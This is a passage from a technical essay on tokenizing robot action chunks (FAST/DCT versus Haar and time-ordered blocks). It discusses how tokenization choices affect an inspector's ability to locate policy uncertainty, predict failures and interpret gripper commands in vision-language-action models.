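| Separate 8-step blocks, time first | First coefficient of the block for steps 17–24 |
| Full Haar, average first | Average of the whole chunk |
| Global DCT, lowest frequency first | Average of the whole chunk |

A full Haar transform does no better than FAST here, because its first coefficient is also global. Earlier coefficients have already fixed the closing time when the policy reaches the detail coefficient for steps 21 and 22, so the policy predicts that coefficient with full confidence. Listing the finest details first would locate the uncertainty within the correct 40 milliseconds, but the policy would then have to predict details before the overall movement. Separate blocks locate the uncertainty to within 8 steps without this drawback.

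Blocks also let an inspector calculate the exact probability of the first 16 commands by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the first two blocks, provided each block has only one possible token sequence. With FAST, the inspector would have to add up the probabilities of every complete sequence that starts with practically the same 16 commands.

Knowing when a policy was uncertain helps an inspector only if that uncertainty helps predict failure. *SAFE* (2025) tested how well different scores separate failed attempts from successful ones on LIBERO, using a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Four scores based on token probabilities reached only 44 to 54 for OpenVLA, which bins one action at a time, and 47 to 69 for π0-FAST. Detectors trained on π0-FAST's internal activity reached 90 to 93 on familiar tasks and 80 to 84 on new ones. OpenVLA's tokens are as local as possible,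 so locality alone evidently doesn't make token probabilities a good warning of failure.

A token's probability concerns the next movement, and the task may still fail for other reasons. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) call this probability a proxy for success and correct it using recorded successes and failures. They fitted a separate correction for each action dimension because some were systematically overconfident and others underconfident. These separate corrections require each token to belong to a single dimension, which BPE doesn't guarantee.

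A policy can also be confidently wrong in situations that its training data don't cover. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) explains that many functions can fit the same demonstrations. A single trained model learns only one of them, so its confidence scores cannot directly measure how much the others would disagree.

### Why not decode the chunk and look?

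An inspector can decode the chunk and plot it to see what a robot will do. Because the DCT is linear, the inspector can also calculate how much each coefficient contributes to each step. If both are easy, local coefficients may seem unnecessary.

Decoding needs a complete, valid sequence. Zhan and colleagues checked this with a FAST policy for stacking buckets. All 300 sequences encoded from demonstrations decoded correctly, but 263 of the 300 that the policy generated had the wrong number of coefficients. Even when the policy always chose the most probable token, 251 failed. The policy was small and trained on fewer than 90 demonstrations, so larger models may fail much less often. When decoding fails, separate blocks would let an inspector read the undamaged parts of the chunk.

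A decoded chunk contains the complete motion, so an inspector can apply a Haar transform to the decoded output of a FAST policy and obtain the gripper table above, apart from small rounding differences. Describing motion by intervals therefore doesn't require a local tokenizer.

No single Haar coefficient gives the command at a step, because several scales overlap there. Both the DCT and the Haar transform are linear, so the command at step t is the sum of the contributions C(k) · b(k, t), where C(k) is a coefficient and b(k, t) is the value of its basis shape at that step. For the gripper command at the 22nd step, the DCT's first three contributions are −0.31, 0.58 and −0.25, and most of the other 29 are nonzero too. Haar has six, which from coarse to fine are −0.31, 0.69, −0.63, 0.75, −0.50 and 1.00, but these also include large terms that partly cancel.

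Decoding helps less with probabilities, because they belong to tokens, not steps. An inspector who knew how uncertain each DCT coefficient was, but treated the coefficients as independent, would spread the uncertainty about the closing time over all 32 commands, although only steps 22 to 25 are in doubt. To place the uncertainty correctly, the inspector would need to know how the coefficients vary together, which the probabilities from one generated sequence don't show.

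The inspector can avoid this problem by generating several chunks, decoding them and comparing them step by step. Li and colleagues tested a method that samples 20 chunks and stops execution where disagreement between them rises most sharply. For π0-FAST, *SAFE* reports that generating 10 samples takes 2.21 times as long as generating one. The inspector can also train a separate network to rate each action in the chunk, as *AsyncVLA* (2025) does for a flow-matching policy. Local tokens would provide a rough version of this information from a single sequence, with no extra network.

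Comparing decoded motion may be the better method. *SAFE* also tested measures of how much successive π0-FAST chunks differ on the steps they share. These measures scored 81 to 85, well above the token probabilities, and one of them needs only a single sample per chunk.

It is also unclear how much a robot gains from acting on where in time its uncertainty lies. In *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), a policy that chose its execution horizon according to its uncertainty succeeded in 61 of 200 trials, about the same as with a fixed 8-step horizon and worse than when executing nearly the whole 16-step chunk. A likely reason is that frequent replanning made the robot switch between different valid ways of making the same movement. This policy generates its actions from random noise, so the result may not carry over to token-based policies.

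### Predictions about steps the robot never takes

If the robot executes only the first 16 steps of the gripper chunk before the next query, every executed command is −1 and the gripper never closes. Yet 31 of the DCT's 32 coefficients are nonzero because of the closing in the discarded steps. An inspector who decodes the chunk can ignore the second half of the motion but cannot remove its influence from the token probabilities.

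For a 32-step chunk with 16 executed steps, 16 of the 32 block coefficients in each dimension affect only discarded steps. A full Haar transform has 15 such coefficients, and the global DCT has none. The share can be much larger when a policy executes less of each chunk. *Self-Refining VLA Sampling* (2026) describes a policy that predicts 50 steps and executes 10, and it measures uncertainty only over those 10. With blocks of 10 steps, an inspector could do the same with token probabilities by leaving out the last four blocks. Generating the blocks in time order also keeps the policy from basing the first block's coefficients on its predictions for the discarded steps.

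### What the coefficient doesn't explain

The finest gripper coefficient shows that the policy commanded the gripper to close between 400 and 440 milliseconds into the chunk, but not why. The coefficient would be the same whether the policy responded to the cup between the gripper's fingers or had learned that the gripper usually closes after the arm has moved down for a certain time.

To tell these explanations apart, an inspector has to change the policy's input. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) replaces one piece of the image or instruction at a time with an average from the training data and measures how the action changes. In the gripper example, an inspector could replace the part of the image that shows the cup. If the policy still closed the gripper at the same moment, the cup's presence in the image probably wasn't the reason. A local coefficient is convenient to monitor in this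 test, but the decoded gripper command would work just as well.

Locality could be more useful for studying the network's internal activity. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging this activity over token positions destroyed information that the actions depended on, so researchers need to keep the positions separate. In FAST, the tenth token covers different coefficients in different chunks, so comparing activity there across chunks mixes unrelated parts of the motion. With blocks, researchers could compare the activity that produces the same 8 steps in every chunk.

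Activity at one token position may also prepare later tokens, so its position doesn't establish its purpose. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts an internal feature as a mechanism only if intervening on it changes the robot's behaviour in the expected way when the policy runs. A feature that activates just before the gripper token must pass the same test before an inspector can call it the reason for the grasp.
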